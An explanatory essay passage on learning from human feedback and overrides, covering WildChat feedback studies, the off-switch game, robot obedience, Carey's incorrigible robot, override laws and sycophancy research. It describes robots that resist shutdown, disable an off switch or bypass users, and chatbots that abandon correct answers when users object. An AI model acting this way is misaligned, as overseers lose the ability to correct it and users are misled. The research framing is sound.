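A user who writes "I asked for two paragraphs" reveals much more than one who clicks thumbs-down, and such a message is close to a clinician's modification. Estimates of how often users write these messages depend on what counts as one. Two teams used language models to classify messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 36% of messages after the first refine the request or give feedback on the answer. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports negative feedback in 17% and praise in 1%.

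*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether a model improves when it trains on answers that take users' complaints into account. It used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write new answers to users' requests, then trained smaller models to imitate them. In one version GPT-4o-mini saw only the request, and in another it also saw the original answer and the user's complaint. The table gives the results for one small model, Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat conversations. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by researchers, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users.

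| What the model trained on | MT-Bench | WildBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing new | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that had led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers that took the complaint into account | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints gave the best result on the short questions and the worst on the complex ones, where the model did worse than before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear. A model that has learned to guess what users left unsaid may then follow their actual instructions less closely.

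Some of the noise may come from the software that found the complaints. When the researchers checked it against conversations they had labelled themselves, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Praise was also unreliable, because some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused, or to encourage it to do something harmful.

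Jin and colleagues had better results with a similar idea. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, rewrite its answers based on users' follow-up messages, then trained it to prefer the rewritten versions. A language model acting as judge preferred the model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% after. But training on answers rewritten without the follow-up messages raised the share to 46.3%, so most of the gain didn't depend on what users wrote. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of how well models follow instructions, rewriting with the messages instead of without them raised the result only from 34.7% to 35.2%.

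The gains also depended heavily on a filter that used reward models to remove poor-quality examples, including rewrites that scored lower than the original answers. With the filter, training improved results by 23.4 points on the tests based on users' conversations and 17.7 on the standard ones. Without it, the gains were 2.5 and 3.3. But like Zalando's forecasts, a reward model can also block a good correction that relies on information the model doesn't have.

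There is evidence that automatic judges make this mistake. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers, for example by reversing a condition in code. They then asked models to improve the answers with or without feedback that explained the error.

| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
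| Large model, planted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Small model, planted errors | 43% | 78% |
| Large model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

The feedback clearly helped, but a strong language model acting as judge often failed to recognise the better answer. Among the large model's answers to real complaints, the judge preferred the version written with feedback just 34% of the time in cases where only that version had fixed the problem. Judges tended to fail on the same problems that models couldn't fix by themselves, so an automatic filter may discard the corrections a model needs most.

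Don-Yehiya and colleagues believe this explains why earlier researchers found feedback unhelpful. But it can't easily explain all of Liu and colleagues' results, because they used the same judge for both tests and saw scores rise on one and fall on the other. There is also reason for some caution about the figures for real complaints. The researchers counted an answer as fixed if another model judged that it addressed the complaint, so they could also have counted answers that gave in to a mistaken user. On these cases, the model's verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). The researchers improved individual answers but didn't train a model on them.

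A justified complaint may apply only to the user who made it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Their software classified only 48% of complaints as applying to everyone who asked the same question. A model that learned from the remaining complaints might offer vegan recipes to people who wanted meat. Learning from many people reduces this risk, and Jin and colleagues found that data from 1,268 users produced a better model than the same amount from ten.

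Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid a separate judge by having the model reassess its own answer after it sees the user's next message. For each word, or part of a word, they calculate

training signal = log(probability of the word given the next message / probability of the word without it)

In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. When the complaint is included in its context, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability. This gives those words a negative training signal, so training makes them rarer. If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing.

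The gains were modest. One model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on 14,000 conversations rich in feedback. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, it rose to 50.7% but got slightly worse at difficult maths and coding questions. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

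A small number of bad labels can teach a reward model to prefer harmful answers to proper refusals. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 examples of feedback from WildChat, and it performed about as well as conventional ones on several tests. Because users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, the researchers used another language model to find such complaints and correct the labels. It corrected 572 labels, or 0.3% of the total. The reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases with the corrections, but in only 28.5% without them.

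This resembles suppression bias, except that users reject the refusals because they are unwelcome, while the nurses reject the drug because it is hard to prescribe. But the corrections also reduced how often the reward model preferred a helpful answer to a refusal on harmless requests, from 97% to 72%. More complaints would not show which balance is better, because users complain about both kinds of refusal.

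## Giving way to a person without agreeing with them

A system that learns from every override will learn some false lessons, but one that ignores overrides is dangerous. Designers can avoid both problems by separating the decision whether to obey, which the system has to make at once, from the decision whether its suggestion was wrong, which it can make later with more evidence.

Suppose a kitchen robot is about to throw out a pot of old soup. It estimates a 70% chance that the owner would rather have the fridge space. If so, throwing the soup out is worth +2. It estimates a 30% chance that the owner is saving the soup for a guest. If so, throwing it out is worth −4. The owner sees the robot from across the room and presses the stop button. At that distance, the owner often mistakes one pot for another and makes the wrong call 40% of the time, whether or not the soup should be thrown out.

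In 100 such situations, the owner would stop the robot 28 times when the soup should be thrown out (40% of 70) and 18 times when it should be kept (60% of 30). So after a stop, there is still a 61% chance that the robot was right. It should leave the soup alone anyway, because a mistake does twice as much harm as a success does good. If it carried on in all 46 cases, it would gain 56 and lose 72. It should also log that throwing the soup out was probably right, with the probability down from 70% to 61%.

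### The off-switch game

A robot with almost any goal has a reason to avoid a shutdown, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would nevertheless leave its off switch alone. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It has three options:

- Act without asking, which yields U, the action's value to the person.
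- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Announce the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A robot that doesn't wait can get either the average value of U or 0, whichever is higher. If it waits for a person who always judges correctly, the good actions go ahead and every bad one becomes 0. The gain from waiting is the smaller of two amounts:

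gain from waiting = min(P(U > 0) × average gain from good actions, P(U < 0) × average loss from bad actions)

Neither amount can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever the action might be either good or bad. For the soup, the amounts are 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Waiting yields 1.4 on average and acting without waiting yields 0.2, so waiting is better by 1.2.

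A perfect judge satisfies all four premises of the argument from override to error, so a stop proves that the action was bad. If the owner instead makes the wrong call with probability e in both directions, waiting yields

0.7 × 2 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 4 × e = 1.4 − 2.6e

| Owner's error rate | Value of waiting (acting alone yields 0.2) | Chance, after a stop, that the robot was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
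| 0% | 1.40 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.88 | 37% |
| 40% | 0.36 | 61% |
| 50% | 0.10 | 70% |

Waiting for the owner's decision is better than acting alone until the owner's error rate reaches about 46%. But once that rate exceeds 30%, the robot is probably right even when the owner stops it. Between 30% and 46%, the robot should therefore obey the owner while still disagreeing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

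gain from waiting = σ² × (average rise in the chance of permission per unit of U) − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is what the robot gains because a person is more likely to allow better actions. The second is what it would lose if the switch were sometimes pressed at random, regardless of the action's worth. If the robot is certain of that worth, σ² is zero and only the loss remains. For example, a robot that is sure an action is worth +2 expects only 1.8 if it waits for someone who wrongly stops it 10% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when people are fallible, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

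Sometimes a robot should not offer a person an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a toddler riding alone to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off button.

Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. In the researchers' calculations, a robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. The result also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If the kitchen robot could disable the switch and check the owner's calendar for a guest before deciding, it might do better than if it waited.

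### Following orders or preferences

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who gives a robot a series of orders. The robot can follow each order literally, or use all the orders so far to estimate what the person prefers and act on that estimate.

Suppose an owner likes strong coffee but presses the button for weak coffee by mistake one morning in five. A robot that always obeys will make the right coffee 80% of the time. A robot that infers the preference can, after a few weeks, make strong coffee every morning. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and that it does better if the person ever makes mistakes, though only by sometimes disobeying.

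But the owner may have ordered weak coffee on purpose, perhaps because they want it after a bad night, and the robot has no data on sleep. It will then overrule the owner on exactly the mornings when the order contains information the robot lacks. In simulations, robots that lacked some of the features people cared about obeyed too rarely, and some did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few. However, extra features can also hide a missing one, as with Bobu and colleagues' robot arms.

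Milli and colleagues also suggest a test for missing features:

1. The robot obeys every order during a trial period.
2. For each order, it finds the preferences that would make that order most likely, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action based on them.
3. If it often would not have, it continues to obey. Otherwise it starts to act on its estimate of the person's preferences.

The test works because some set of preferences can explain almost any single order, so a robot that can't explain an order probably lacks the relevant feature. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, the test improved the performance of robots with missing features, and the others did just as well as before. Another advantage of estimating preferences this way is that the robot's choices don't depend on how reliable it assumes the person to be.

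Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should "err on the side of obedience".

### A stop button that doesn't depend on the robot's estimates

These results assume that the robot's uncertainty covers the ways in which it might be wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a programming error can break this assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

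In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. One robot in ten has a plus sign in its code where there should be a minus, so it calculates the −50 as +54. This robot takes the risky action even if the person tells it to shut down, because it treats the instruction only as information about which case it is in, and it calculates that the risky action is good in both. The disaster happens in 5% of games, causing an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the person could ever gain.

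If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and press the button if the robot starts the risky one. Working robots then earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9.

But a faulty robot may still keep the person from using the button. Programmers could give it a large reward for shutting down, but then working robots would shut down too. They could instead compensate it for exactly what it expects to lose, but this is fragile, because the robot will use the button's parts for something else if it gains even slightly by doing so. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify and that can override everything else, together with a main system that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks this is feasible but doesn't offer a complete design.

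The trial period that Milli and colleagues propose can also fail. Suppose a robot's software records "stop" and "slow down" as the same action. The robot will predict every order during the trial, but afterwards it will slow down when it should stop.

A separate stop mechanism also makes it easier to keep honest records. If the robot obeys only when it estimates that obeying is best, its programmers may be tempted to make it trust people more than the evidence warrants. They have less reason to do this when the button works regardless of the robot's estimate, so the log can show the actual figure of 61%.

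### When each side has private information

The person in the original off-switch game knows the value of the action. In practice, the person and the AI may each have information the other lacks. A courier may know about roadworks, for example, while the app has data on traffic two miles ahead. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study such cases with an assistant that has some code to delete a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

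| Value of running the code | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer has the old version | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission, the user has to answer without knowing which code the assistant has. The user's best policy is then to say yes on the new version and no on the old one, which yields 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs code for the old version without asking and asks only about code for the new one, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4, or 1.75. So it can be best for an assistant to bypass a perfectly rational user who shares its goal.

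If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user would make the right decision every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions. But limited communication can lead to less deference under the best policy than no communication, and the same can happen when the person learns more or the assistant knows less.

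*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a system of this type is guaranteed to shut down whenever an attentive person would ask it to. One condition is that the system has access to what the person has observed. An app that can't detect the roadworks doesn't meet this condition, which is another reason to make it obey the courier by design.

### A right to be wrong

In most of these models, the case for obeying a person depends on how good their judgement is. By that standard, most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study should lose the right to override their algorithm. But some reasons for letting people override a system don't depend on how accurate those people are.

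People who have to answer for a decision need the power to change it. A hospital that discourages nurses from overriding its software shouldn't be able to blame a nurse for not overriding it. According to CalMatters, a California bill, AB 2575, would have barred those who develop, select or deploy clinical software from arguing in court that they weren't liable because a clinician failed to override it. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill, *AB 2575* (2026), adds that employers would have had to tell staff they could override the software when they judged an override appropriate for the patient.

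Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he objected to the bill's protections against retaliation because they would have made the state's Labor Commissioner rule on clinical standards. He didn't mention the liability provision. He signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement. The law therefore protects that judgement in general, but lacks the specific safeguards that AB 2575 would have given clinicians who disagree with the software.

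Consent is another reason to give way. Patients can refuse an operation even when it would help them. Senator Ed Markey appealed to patients' wishes when he told MeriTalk that they "like humans making decisions about their healthcare". He sponsored the U.S. Congress' *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill to protect health professionals who override AI. LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025) shows no action on the bill since its introduction in October 2025. National Nurses United, a union, supports the bill because nurses have clinical expertise, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Evidence that nurses often override good advice would weaken the union's argument but not Markey's. But consent justifies overrides only in people's own affairs. A defendant hasn't consented to a judge's mistakes, so the judge's right to override has to rest on something else, such as accountability.

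A system may also misjudge its own accuracy. Suppose the kitchen robot is 95% sure that the soup should go, and the owner makes the wrong call only 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting alone yields 1.70 and waiting yields 1.69, so it should ignore the owner. But if the true probability is 70%, acting alone yields 0.20 and waiting yields 1.14. The robot therefore expects to gain 0.01 by ignoring the owner, but on average it loses 0.94. A person's right to override protects against this overconfidence, which the robot can't detect from its own estimates.

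Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives the people overseeing high-risk systems the power to override them, regardless of how often those people are right. It also requires that they be able to understand the system's limits and remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

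Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July regulation that amended the Act, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

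### When a user says the answer is wrong

A chatbot can't always separate obedience from belief. If it changes a factual answer because a user objects, it also makes a new factual claim. This is a form of sycophancy, the problem that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) measured how two small models responded when users objected to their answers. The models switched to a wrong answer in 42% and 43% of the cases where they had been right, but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong answers. A follow-up with eight models, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), found that the gap between these two rates shrank as models grew, and that the rates were about equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

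A model that changes its right and wrong answers at the same rate when a person objects can still become less accurate. If it gets 80 of 100 questions right and changes 30% of each group, it loses 24 right answers and gains at most six. Objections help such a model on balance only if it corrects its wrong answers at a much higher rate than it abandons its right ones.

Large models can also be easy to sway, especially when the user gives an argument. In *Who Flips?* (2026), researchers had models write arguments against correct answers and showed them to seven frontier models that had answered correctly. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. On average, longer arguments were hardly more effective than short ones, but all seven models gave way more often when the researchers attributed the argument to the model itself.

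How users phrase an objection also affects whether a model gives way. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated "I think you are wrong" from the rival answer that usually comes with it, and found that for short factual questions the rival answer had almost all of the effect. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 tests on eleven frontier models. The models that best resisted users who asserted the opposite were often not the ones that best resisted users who merely questioned the answer, so a single sycophancy score can be misleading.

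Models that resist objections may also resist valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had got wrong, with a user who tentatively suggested the right answer. Models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for its Sonnet 5. When a more credible source made the same suggestion, Opus 5's rate rose only to 27%, while Sonnet 5's rose to 98%. Opus 5 seems less sycophantic largely because it changes its answers less often, whoever makes the suggestion.

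The trade-off isn't inevitable, though. Another training method in the 2025 paper produced models that accepted 65% to 80% of valid corrections and still resisted sycophancy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) proposes separately measuring how often a model abandons a right answer when the user offers no new information and how often it corrects a wrong one when the user supplies evidence.

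### A calibrated reply

An objection without reasons is still some evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose a chatbot is 90% sure that a bridge opened in 1932, and the user replies, "That's wrong." If users object to wrong answers three times as often as to right ones, the odds of an error rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which makes the chance of an error 25%. The chatbot should keep its answer but express less confidence. If it had been only 60% sure, the chance of an error would rise from 40% to 67%, and it should withdraw the answer. It still wouldn't know the right date, because the user hasn't suggested one.

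If the user repeats the objection without adding anything, the chatbot should barely change its estimate, since the second objection probably has the same cause as the first. It should change its estimate a lot if the user says that a plaque on the bridge gives the date as 1931.

*BASIL* (2025) uses Bayes' rule as a standard for measuring sycophancy. It also compares how much a model changes its estimate in response to the user's opinion and to an unnamed third party's. Any difference is suspect if the user knows no more than the third party. But on a question about the user's own street, the model should give the user's opinion more weight.

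The chatbot can also gather more evidence by rechecking its answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that an objection without any content can lead a model to correct itself if it can reason before it replies. If it can't, it is more likely just to give in. Huang and Zhang similarly found that one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without any written work.

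The chatbot should recheck the date, say what it found and how sure it is, and ask where the user's information comes from. If the user still wants 1931 on a poster for their own event, the chatbot can write 1931 and mention that its sources give 1932.
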